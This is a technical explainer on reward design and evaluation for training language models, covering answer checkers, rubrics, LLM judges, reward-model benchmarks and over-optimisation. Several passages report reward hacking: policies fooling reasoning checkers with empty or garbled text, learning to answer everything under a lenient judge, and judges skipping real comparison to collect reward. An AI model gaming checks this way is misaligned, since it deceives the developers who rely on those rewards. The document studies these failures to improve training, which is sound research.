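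When the rules accepted an answer from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of its correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four sets. On a set of general science questions, one checker accepted just 47% of correct answers. Rules may mishandle units, for example by marking "180 minutes" wrong when the reference is "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) attributes most rejections of correct answers to ordinary language in the answer or the reference.

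Some of these rejections do little harm, since a policy can learn to write "1/2" if that is the form the checker accepts. Hard questions with complicated answers are a bigger problem. Most of the studies in this section train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the checker rejects every correct solution to a hard question, all the answers score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. Huang and colleagues found that wrongful rejections became more common as the models writing the answers got stronger.

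They therefore added a second step, in which a small language model reviews only the answers the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this two-step checker averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. On the science questions, the gain was 3.6 points. Training took about 26% longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

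However, a more accurate checker doesn't always produce a better policy. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model for checking, it recovered 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, but the policy trained with it reached only 55.6%. Policies can discover text that a checker wrongly accepts, and some fine-tuned checkers were especially vulnerable to this. Empty characters or garbled text easily fooled all the checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Checkers that give a verdict directly were harder to fool, and a policy trained with one of them showed no sign of exploiting it.

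### Similarity to a reference answer

Equivalence rules don't work for summaries or medical advice, where two good answers can differ in content as well as in form. A developer can instead reward an answer for resembling the reference. The best-known measure for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases an answer shares with the reference. In its simplest version, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

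Suppose the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney." shares five of its six words with the reference and scores 10/12, or 0.83, while "Canberra." scores 2/7, or 0.29. The wrong answer scores higher because the measure rewards shared wording and gives "Canberra" no more weight than "of".

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared a learned reward with ROUGE, which measures a summary's word overlap with a reference summary. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised summaries against it. People judged the results better than summaries optimised for ROUGE. The learned reward had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of judgement that decided the comparison. But the goal was to produce summaries that people judged to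 be good, and word overlap was a poor substitute for that judgement.

A newer approach bases the reward on the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called JEPO, which has the policy write out its reasoning c and then rewards that reasoning by log π(y* | x, c), where y* is the reference. JEPO needs no checker, so it can also train on proofs and other material that no program can verify. But the reward still depends on how the reference is worded. Suppose the reference is "1/2". If one line of reasoning leads the policy to write "1/2" with probability 0.9, and another, equally sound, leads it to write "0.5" with probability 0.9 and "1/2" with probability 0.1, the rewards are −0.11 and −2.30.

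A language model can also compare the answer with the reference and score it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge with 1.5 billion parameters is given the problem, the policy's answer and a correct solution. It writes a one-sentence judgement, then scores correctness and coherence from 1 to 5. The policy's reward is the correctness score, rescaled to between 0 and 2, plus some points for formatting. Such a judge can accept "0.5" for "1/2" and may recognise a proof that takes a different route from the reference, but a weak judge may only check whether the two look alike.

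Showing the judge a reference answer can make its marks considerably more useful for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical conversations, with GPT-4o-mini marking its answers from 1 to 10. On 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the trained model scored 23.9% when the judge had seen only the prompt and the answer during training, and 31.7% when the judge had also seen a reference answer.

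A judge without a reference answer may be too lenient. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) gives a policy 1 point if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a perfect grader, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the policy is right more than half the time. But one judge built on a Qwen model accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. At that rate, answering scores about 0.75 on average, and the policies trained with this judge learned to answer everything. Raising the judge's threshold makes it accept fewer answers, but doesn't by itself make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

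### Rubrics scored item by item

A rubric replaces the single mark with a list of criteria that a judge can check one at a time. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a single criterion, "matches the reference", gives back the simple correctness reward.

Language models wrote a separate rubric for each prompt from its reference answer. One prompt describes a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky.

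The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. The cautious answer recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of correcting too fast, but shows no calculation. The full-dose answer calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it within four hours. The published example has numerical weights, but the researchers replaced them during training with fixed values for four labels: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). During training, an answer earns the pitfall weight by avoiding the mistake.

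| Criterion | Weight in the example | Weight in training | Cautious answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over 4 hours | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose | 3 | 0.7 | No | No |
| Interprets the base deficit (a blood measure) as severe acidosis | 2 | 0.3 | No | No |
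| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Pitfall: omits the risks of rapid correction | −1 | 0.9 | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Reward with the training weights | | | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The rewards rank the two answers correctly, but the dangerous full-dose answer still gets about two-thirds as much reward as the cautious one, because it gets credit for correct arithmetic. If a lenient judge also gave it credit for showing its steps, the full-dose answer's reward would rise to 0.45. With the weights in the published example, it would then score 0.48, above the cautious answer's 0.43. A developer can prevent this by rewarding only answers that give the safe dose.

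The rubric also shares the limits of its reference answer. If doctors would accept a different cautious dose, an answer recommending it would still fail the second criterion, because that criterion requires an exact match. A rubric also gives no credit for anything its author left out. For the Canberra question, the rubric's author has to decide whether background information deserves a point, and that decision applies to readers who want the information and to those who don't.

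Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of using the rubrics. A judge either checks each item separately, and the formula above adds up the results, or reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. The overall mark generally worked better, although it makes the reward harder to inspect. The table compares the overall marks with marks given without a rubric, on the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

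| Basis for the judge's mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference | 35.9% |

Using either a reference or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and basing the rubric on a reference added another 4. The weakest rubric method beat marking against a reference by only 0.3 points, which the paper calls significant without reporting a margin of error. The method in the last row seems to be the same one that scored 37.2% in a separate test of rubric design, so differences of about a point probably mean little. That test also gives reason to doubt that careful weighting helps, since removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%.

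HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, which favours policies trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a fairer test made up of difficult multiple-choice science questions, policies trained with science rubrics did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than policies trained on scores given without a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria for every prompt, such as "the response is concise", did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required.

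Rubrics can also supplement a correctness check. A wrong argument can lead to the right answer, and a reward for the final answer alone would reinforce that argument. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions. It also reports that combining correctness rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

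### Judges trained to name the chosen answer

Scoring answers against a rubric or a reference requires a judge that can read. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train such judges to reason in text before giving a verdict, which requires a reward for the judge. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant rule as 1 point for a verdict that matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. If that preference is an annotator's pick, the exact-match target now applies to the judge, whose reward depends only on whether it names the chosen answer, however sensible the criteria it writes.

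Three systems from 2025 illustrate the rule. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles, critiques each answer against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that first classifies the task. It writes a weighted rubric if the task is a conversation, and if the task requires reasoning, it solves the problem itself before comparing the two answers. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes judges trained at Meta on pairs of answers.

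| System | Output | Reward for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | A score for each of n answers | +1 if the labelled best answer alone has the top score, otherwise −1 |
| RM-R1 | The better of two answers | +1 if it matches the label, otherwise −1 |
| J1 | The better of two answers | 1 if it matches the label, otherwise 0 |

Suppose an annotator picks B, "It's Canberra.", from the usual set. If DeepSeek-GRM scores A and B at 9, C at 8 and D at 1, its reward is −1, because A ties with B. If it scores B at 9, D at 8, A at 2 and C at 1, its reward is +1, although it has put "Sydney." far above "Canberra." The softmax loss would be only moderate in the first case, because the chosen answer ties for the top score. DeepSeek-GRM's rule is equally strict for a single answer with a known rating. If the correct score is 8, its reward is −1 whether it gives a 7 or a 1.

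The rule is less troubling if the labels are reliable. J1's training data contain no human choices. For 5,000 math problems, the losing answer has a wrong result, so an exact match is the appropriate target. For 17,000 chat prompts, the losing answer responds to a deliberately altered version of the prompt. That answer is usually worse, but it might be just as good if the alteration is small.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the reward to make verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. Their 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 37% of pairs from one benchmark when they swapped the two answers. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 29%. Another version scores each answer separately and earns the reward if it gives the better answer the higher score. Order can't affect this version, but it gave equal scores to 9% of pairs.

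Punishing wrong verdicts with −1 instead of 0 brought no consistent benefit. This is expected, because GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which makes the two rules equivalent. The scores still differed by 6 points on one benchmark and by 3 in the opposite direction on another, which gives a rough idea of how much results can vary by chance.

### Graded rewards and rewards for reasons

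If exact match is too crude, a reward that gives partial credit may be an improvement. In *REAL*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on judges that score single answers. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge that had already had supervised training, and measured how well its scores correlated with reference scores on four benchmarks, with 100 meaning perfect correlation.

| Reward for the judge | Average correlation |
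|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.2 |
| 1 for the exact score, otherwise 0 | 64.1 |
| Minus the squared error of the score | 63.4 |
| *REAL* | 67.9 |

Partial credit alone didn't help. The explanation in the paper is that the judge already gave the right score on many attempts, and that both simple rules then treat all of those attempts alike. *REAL* instead uses the probability that the judge gives to every possible score. If s is the correct score and the judge gives score k with probability π(k | x, c) after reasoning c, its average score is ŷ = Σ_k k π(k | x, c), and the reward is

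−(ŷ − s)² + λ log π(s | x, c)

Suppose the correct score is 5. The judge assigns 5 a probability of 90% after one line of reasoning and 80% after another, with the remaining probability on 4 in both cases. The average scores are 4.9 and 4.8, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, and the first line of reasoning gets the higher reward.

*REAL* also trains the final score directly through the gradient of this reward, a step the paper presents as essential. But the correlation was still 67.3 without this step, so the more detailed reward seems to explain most of the gain. The improvement came from the three benchmarks that differed from the training data. On the fourth, exact match was slightly ahead, 93.7 to 93.2.

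Another approach rewards the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used a dataset in which human experts explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and another model matched these to the points the judge listed. The judge's reward is zero if its verdict is wrong. Otherwise, the reward is a score that is higher when the judge finds more of the expert's reasons and lists them earlier. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third points match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42.

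This changed the results more than most other variations of the reward did. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone and 82.0% when trained with the combined reward. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 70.0% to 79.1%. When the larger judges supplied the reward for training a policy, the combined version raised the policy's creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%.

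Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. The share of human reasons that the judge found fell from 25% to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. After training on verdicts, 62% of the points the judge listed praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18% before. The evidence from Wang and colleagues shows that a judge stops checking carefully when it can get the reward without doing so. They call this "deceptive alignment", though the term usually refers to a model hiding its aims. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

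Human explanations are expensive, so other methods have a model assess the reasoning. In *R-Align* (2026), the judge gets 1 point only if its verdict is right and a second judge accepts its analysis. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no reference explanations, but compares several justifications that reach the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer those that are valid and support that verdict. Both methods add information beyond the verdict, but the judge will inherit any blind spots of the model that assesses the reasoning.

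### When a human choice is the better signal

A correctness check works best when an answer is right or wrong and annotators can't easily tell which. Someone without medical training might well prefer the confident full-dose answer about bicarbonate. Human choices are more useful when people can recognise quality that nobody can specify in advance, as with the cheerful story continuations that Ziegler and colleagues collected. A reference story would be one of many good ones, and a rubric could include cheerfulness, but the judge would still have to decide what reads well.

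Results on the PPE benchmark fit this division. One part of the benchmark uses people's preferences between chatbots, and the other uses questions with checkable answers. Whitehouse and colleagues list DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a conventional reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on 237,000 preference pairs, at 68.3% on human preferences and 66.7% on correctness. Their own judge, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters trained to reason on synthetic pairs, scored slightly lower on preferences, at 66.3%, but higher on correctness, at 72.9%. The two models differ in size, data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human choices.

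Language models are also imperfect substitutes for people in writing criteria. Even the best models Wang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, found only about 40% of the reasons that human experts gave. Newer models may do better, and two careful people might also give different reasons. But a rubric written entirely by a model could easily omit reasons that decide people's choices. A developer can look for these gaps by collecting people's choices on a sample of prompts and reading the cases where annotators prefer the answer with the lower rubric score.

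A single prompt can also use both signals. For the Canberra question, a checker can reject "Sydney." and pass the other three answers, and an annotator can then choose between the brief answer and the one with background. The annotator's choice would record only a preference between correct answers. The policy's reward could require correctness first, so that an appealing style never makes up for naming the wrong city.

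## How to check a trained reward model

A developer can look for signs of the faults described so far. The first two checks below need only choices held back from training, while the others need new answers, new labels or another training run.

### Accuracy on held-out choices

Before training, the developer sets aside some prompts with all their answers and labels. The split has to be by prompt, because a test on "It's Canberra." is too easy if the model has already trained on "Canberra." for the same prompt. Accuracy is the share of held-out answer sets in which the model gives its highest score to the answer the annotator chose.

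Guessing among n answers gives an accuracy of 1/n, so results for different set sizes aren't directly comparable. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, tested a model on helpfulness questions from the RMB benchmark. It picked the best of two answers 80.0% of the time and the best of three 68.2% of the time, but the second result is further above chance, by 34.9 percentage points compared with 30.0.

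The highest possible accuracy depends on how often annotators agree. By the earlier estimate, four-way labels with 60% agreement allow an accuracy of about 76%, and labels with 38% agreement allow only about 56%. A model that matches 55% of choices is close to the maximum for the second set of labels but far below it for the first. To estimate this maximum, the developer needs at least two labels for each of a few hundred held-out sets.

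This check tests whether one reward per answer, computed from the text alone, can account for the choices. Accuracy far below the ceiling means the model has too little data or something outside the text drives the choices. Accuracy above the ceiling suggests test prompts have leaked into the training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the second release of the Skywork training data left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench test prompts.

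High accuracy on held-out sets doesn't rule out the bias from near-duplicates, because those sets contain near-duplicates too. In the earlier example with two short answers and one detailed one, a model that always ranks the detailed answer first is right 40% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any model can reach on those sets.

### Calibration of the predicted probabilities

Annotators should pick 70% of the answers that the model gives a 70% chance of winning. To test this, the developer computes the softmax probability of every held-out candidate, groups the candidates into bands such as 60–70%, and compares each band's average prediction with the share of its candidates that won. One label per set is enough because each band pools candidates from many sets.

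Suppose that, in pairs where the model gives the higher-scored answer a 90% chance of winning, that answer wins only 75% of the time. The model has learned a score gap of 2.2, but a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.1, probably because the model overfitted single labels. The developer can correct this by dividing all scores by a constant chosen to minimise the held-out loss, here about 2. The order of the scores stays the same, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answers, but in reinforcement learning the division has the same effect as doubling β.

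A calibration check tests whether the softmax turns reward gaps into the right probabilities. It can't show that the gaps measure quality, because even a well-calibrated model has larger gaps on prompts where annotators make fewer errors.

A related test is whether the model is more accurate when it is more confident. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that draws 32 random scores for each answer, and measured uncertainty by how often the order of the two answers' scores reversed. Excluding the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs from 80.8% to 88.1%. On five sets of questions with checkable answers, the average gain was only 2.8 points. The same test can be run on an ordinary reward model, using the gap between its top two scores as the measure of confidence.

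### Comparing pairs with larger sets

A developer can test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by training one model on n-way choices and another on pairs, using the same prompts and annotators, and comparing how they order new answers. The annotators must judge the pairs separately, since splitting each n-way win into pairs would preserve the bias from the n-way format. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds give a baseline. If the baseline models disagree on 8% of new pairs, but the n-way model and the pair model disagree on 20%, the format of the question has changed what the models learned.

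The answers that changed rank can show why the rankings differ. If answers with many paraphrases rank lower in the set model, near-duplicates are the likely cause. If compromise answers rank lower, annotators probably have different tastes.

To save compute, one can skip the second training run and only test the set model on newly labelled pairs. In Xu and colleagues' PaLM 2 experiment, this test would have shown an accuracy below 50% when about 70% was possible. With 500 new pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, so a failure of that size would be obvious.

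### Adding paraphrases to the training sets

The developer can also create near-duplicates. Suppose answer A wins 40% of the time in a group of sets. The developer adds a paraphrase of A to each set and asks annotators to choose again. If IIA holds and the paraphrase is as good as A, the two together should win 0.8/1.4 of the time, or 57%. If annotators treat the two as one option, the pair will still win 40% of the time. With 200 sets, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the developer can tell these cases apart before training anything.

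The developer can then retrain on the enlarged sets to measure how much the violation distorts the rewards. If the two versions split A's 40% evenly, the softmax loss can lower A's reward relative to the other answers by up to ln 2, or 0.69. If the drop is much larger than the usual difference between two training runs, the developer should remove near-duplicates or count votes by group.

A different test is to score paraphrases with the finished model. Malik and colleagues describe ReWordBench, which makes small changes such as typos and paraphrases to an existing benchmark. This shows whether a model is sensitive to wording, but a model could still pass if it gave every short answer the same overly low score.

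### Scoring several correct answers

A developer can check how much harm the exact-match target has done by scoring several correct answers and some wrong ones to the same prompt. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the correct answers should have similar scores.

In RewardBench 2, the prompts with several right answers form a group called Ties. The group's score is a weighted combination of two tests. The first checks whether all the correct answers score above all the wrong ones, and the second checks whether the margin between correct and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. The half-trained model from the running example gives the correct answers scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and gives "Sydney." a score of −1. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the margin and the gap are both 1.0.

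Small models do very badly on Ties. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), baseline reward models built on Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored 5.5 and 6.1 out of 100. More varied training data can help considerably. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on pairs, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their best models scored 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. With a Llama model of similar size, combining the datasets raised the score only from about 70 to 76.4.

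### RewardBench 2 and its successors

The benchmark's other five groups use the best-of-four format. They test factual accuracy, following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", mathematics, safety, and whether an answer stays on topic. The final score is the unweighted average of the six group scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count for as much as the 495 about staying on topic. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that models have trained on them.

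The table shows some of Malik and colleagues' 2025 results. The LMUnit, Gemini and Claude models are language models used as judges, and the rest are conventional reward models.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
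| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 70B | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.3 |

In Wang and colleagues' comparison from September 2026, another Skywork model has the top score, 78.2. Neither comparison includes the strongest language models of 2026, which may do better as judges. Some studies leave out part of the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics*, for example, dropped the Ties group and kept the other 1,763 prompts.

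A newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), pairs an answer that meets a particular user's needs with one that deliberately ignores them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. Most of the models saw only the question and the answers, not the user's history, so they had to rely on preferences that many people share. The rejected answers also scored slightly lower for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, which may have made the test easier. Another newer benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, tests mixed text and images, where top judges reach 66–75% accuracy and people more than 90%.

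### What benchmark scores predict

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-n sampling, with 16 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and their average performance on seven tasks was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because a stronger one got most questions right, which left few wrong answers for the reward models to rule out. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

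The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The Tulu model scored 54.1 before this training. The last two columns of the table average scores over different tasks, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
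| Three poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama models had the best benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but barely improved the policy. Among the nine models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A very low score is therefore a useful warning, but developers can't use scores to choose between decent reward models for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring model's training recipe to one's own policy instead of using the finished reward model.

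Wang and colleagues' results also show a mismatch between benchmark scores and policy performance. ArmoRM, an older reward model, beat theirs on RewardBench 2 by 66.5 to 65.6, but the policy trained with their model scored 74.8 on the MT-Bench chat test, compared with 71.5 for the one trained with ArmoRM. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of reinforcement learning.

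### Testing on the current policy's answers

Because public benchmarks contain other models' answers, the developer also needs labels on answers from the policy in training. Every few hundred training steps, annotators can choose among a mix of answers from the current policy and the starting model. The developer then compares the reward model's accuracy on the new answers with its original held-out accuracy. This tests whether what the reward model learned from the base distribution still applies.

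A fall in accuracy on the policy's new answers suggests a problem with the reward model, unless annotators also agree less about those answers. The developer should measure agreement again, because several good answers can be harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, even for a perfect model. The clearest warning sign is that the average reward keeps rising after the rate at which annotators prefer the policy's answers has stopped rising.

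### Guessing the source from the reward

A reward model may have learned to recognise who wrote an answer. To check, the developer takes answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as people and a language model, and keeps the pairs on which several annotators split evenly. If the developer then guesses that the higher-scoring answer in each pair came from a person, the guess should be right about half the time. If it is right 80% of the time, the reward depends on the source in a way that annotators' preferences don't explain. To test for length instead, the developer can guess that the longer answer in each pair has the higher score.

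Using all the pairs would be misleading, because if annotators consistently prefer human answers by a small margin, say 55% to 45%, a perfect reward model will put the human answer first every time.

Malik and colleagues found a mild version of this fault. They had reward models rank the answers that eight language models gave to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models did. This happened with both training datasets they compared. Test sets, like training sets, should therefore include answers from several models.

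### Why selection magnifies small errors

Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores 2.50 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 above the mean. The other 1.25 is error, because picking the highest score favours answers that the reward model happens to overestimate, even though it isn't biased towards any answer in advance.

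In this example, drawing more answers still helps, and the top-scoring answer of 1,000 is 2.29 better than average. Drawing more answers makes the chosen answer worse when the model's largest errors are on bad answers, a problem called over-optimisation. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it useless but earns it the top score, while the model orders all other answers correctly. The model is right on 99.8% of random pairs, but best-of-n sampling picks a flawed answer 0.4% of the time with four answers, 1.6% with 16, and 63% with 1,000.

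### Recent theory and measurements

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a bound that contains both effects. Let ε be the share of random pairs on which the reward model and the true reward disagree, and let N be the number of answers drawn. The win rate is the probability of beating a random answer from the model being sampled. Apart from a constant factor, best-of-n sampling falls short of the win rate of any comparison policy by at most

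N ε log(1/ε) + E_M, where M = N / log(1/ε)

The first term is the loss from over-optimisation, which grows with N, and the second is the loss from drawing too few answers. E_M is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the sampled model's probability for the same answers, so it shrinks as N grows. In the example above, ε is 0.002, so Nε is 0.032 for 16 answers and 2 for 1,000. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at 1,000 answers.

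Sriraman and Block also prove that, if the developer chooses N well, no other method that only draws answers and looks at their scores can beat best-of-n sampling by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. An earlier analysis, which they discuss, concluded that best-of-n sampling was suboptimal, but it assumed a small squared error in the reward and measured the average true reward instead of the win rate. The choice of measure matters when some answers are dangerous, because the win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as any other loss.

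Best-of-n sampling still gets worse if N is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N answers, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks from the top 50. In the example, this reduces the chance of a flawed answer from 63% to 2%, and the reward model still scores the chosen answer above a random one 97.5% of the time. Drawing more answers no longer weakens the guarantee, but the developer has to choose M.

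These results don't cover reinforcement learning, where overrating an answer is more dangerous. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as before. But in reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 1 point can multiply its odds against an equally good one by about 22,000.

Wang and colleagues measured best-of-n sampling on questions with checkable answers. With their own reward model, accuracy rose from 51.2% with two answers to 56.2% with eight and 57.6% with 32, while some older reward models levelled off or got worse as the number of answers (N) grew large. Noise in the scores also lowered performance. Their model scored 56.5% on RewardBench 2 with one score drawn at random per answer, and 65.6% with the average of 32 scores. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each answer's average score helped by less than 0.4 points. A developer can plot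 accuracy against N for a few hundred prompts with known answers and choose an N below the point where accuracy starts to fall.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy far below the ceiling | Too little data, or reasons for the choice that the text doesn't contain | Collect more varied labels and record the annotators' instructions and goals |
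| Held-out accuracy above the ceiling | Test prompts in the training data | Remove the overlap and split by prompt |
| Favourites win less often than predicted | Overfitting to single labels | Train for fewer passes, or divide the scores by a constant |
| Pair and set models order answers differently | Near-duplicates or mixed tastes | Remove near-duplicates, count votes by group, or collect pairs |
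| Adding a paraphrase lowers an answer's reward | Votes split between similar answers | Remove near-duplicates or count votes by group |
| Large gaps between equally correct answers | Exact-match targets with one label per set | Let annotators mark ties or sets of acceptable answers |
| Accuracy falls on the current policy's answers, but agreement doesn't | The policy has moved away from the training data | Label new answers mixed with old ones, then retrain |
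| Reward predicts the source when annotators are evenly split | Winners and losers came from different sources | Mix the sources in every set and hide them from annotators |
| Reward rises but annotators see no improvement | Over-optimisation | Lower N, pick at random from the top scores, or raise β |
| Good benchmark score but poor PPO results | Reward model and policy have different base models or prompts | Retrain the reward model from the policy's own base model, on matching prompts |
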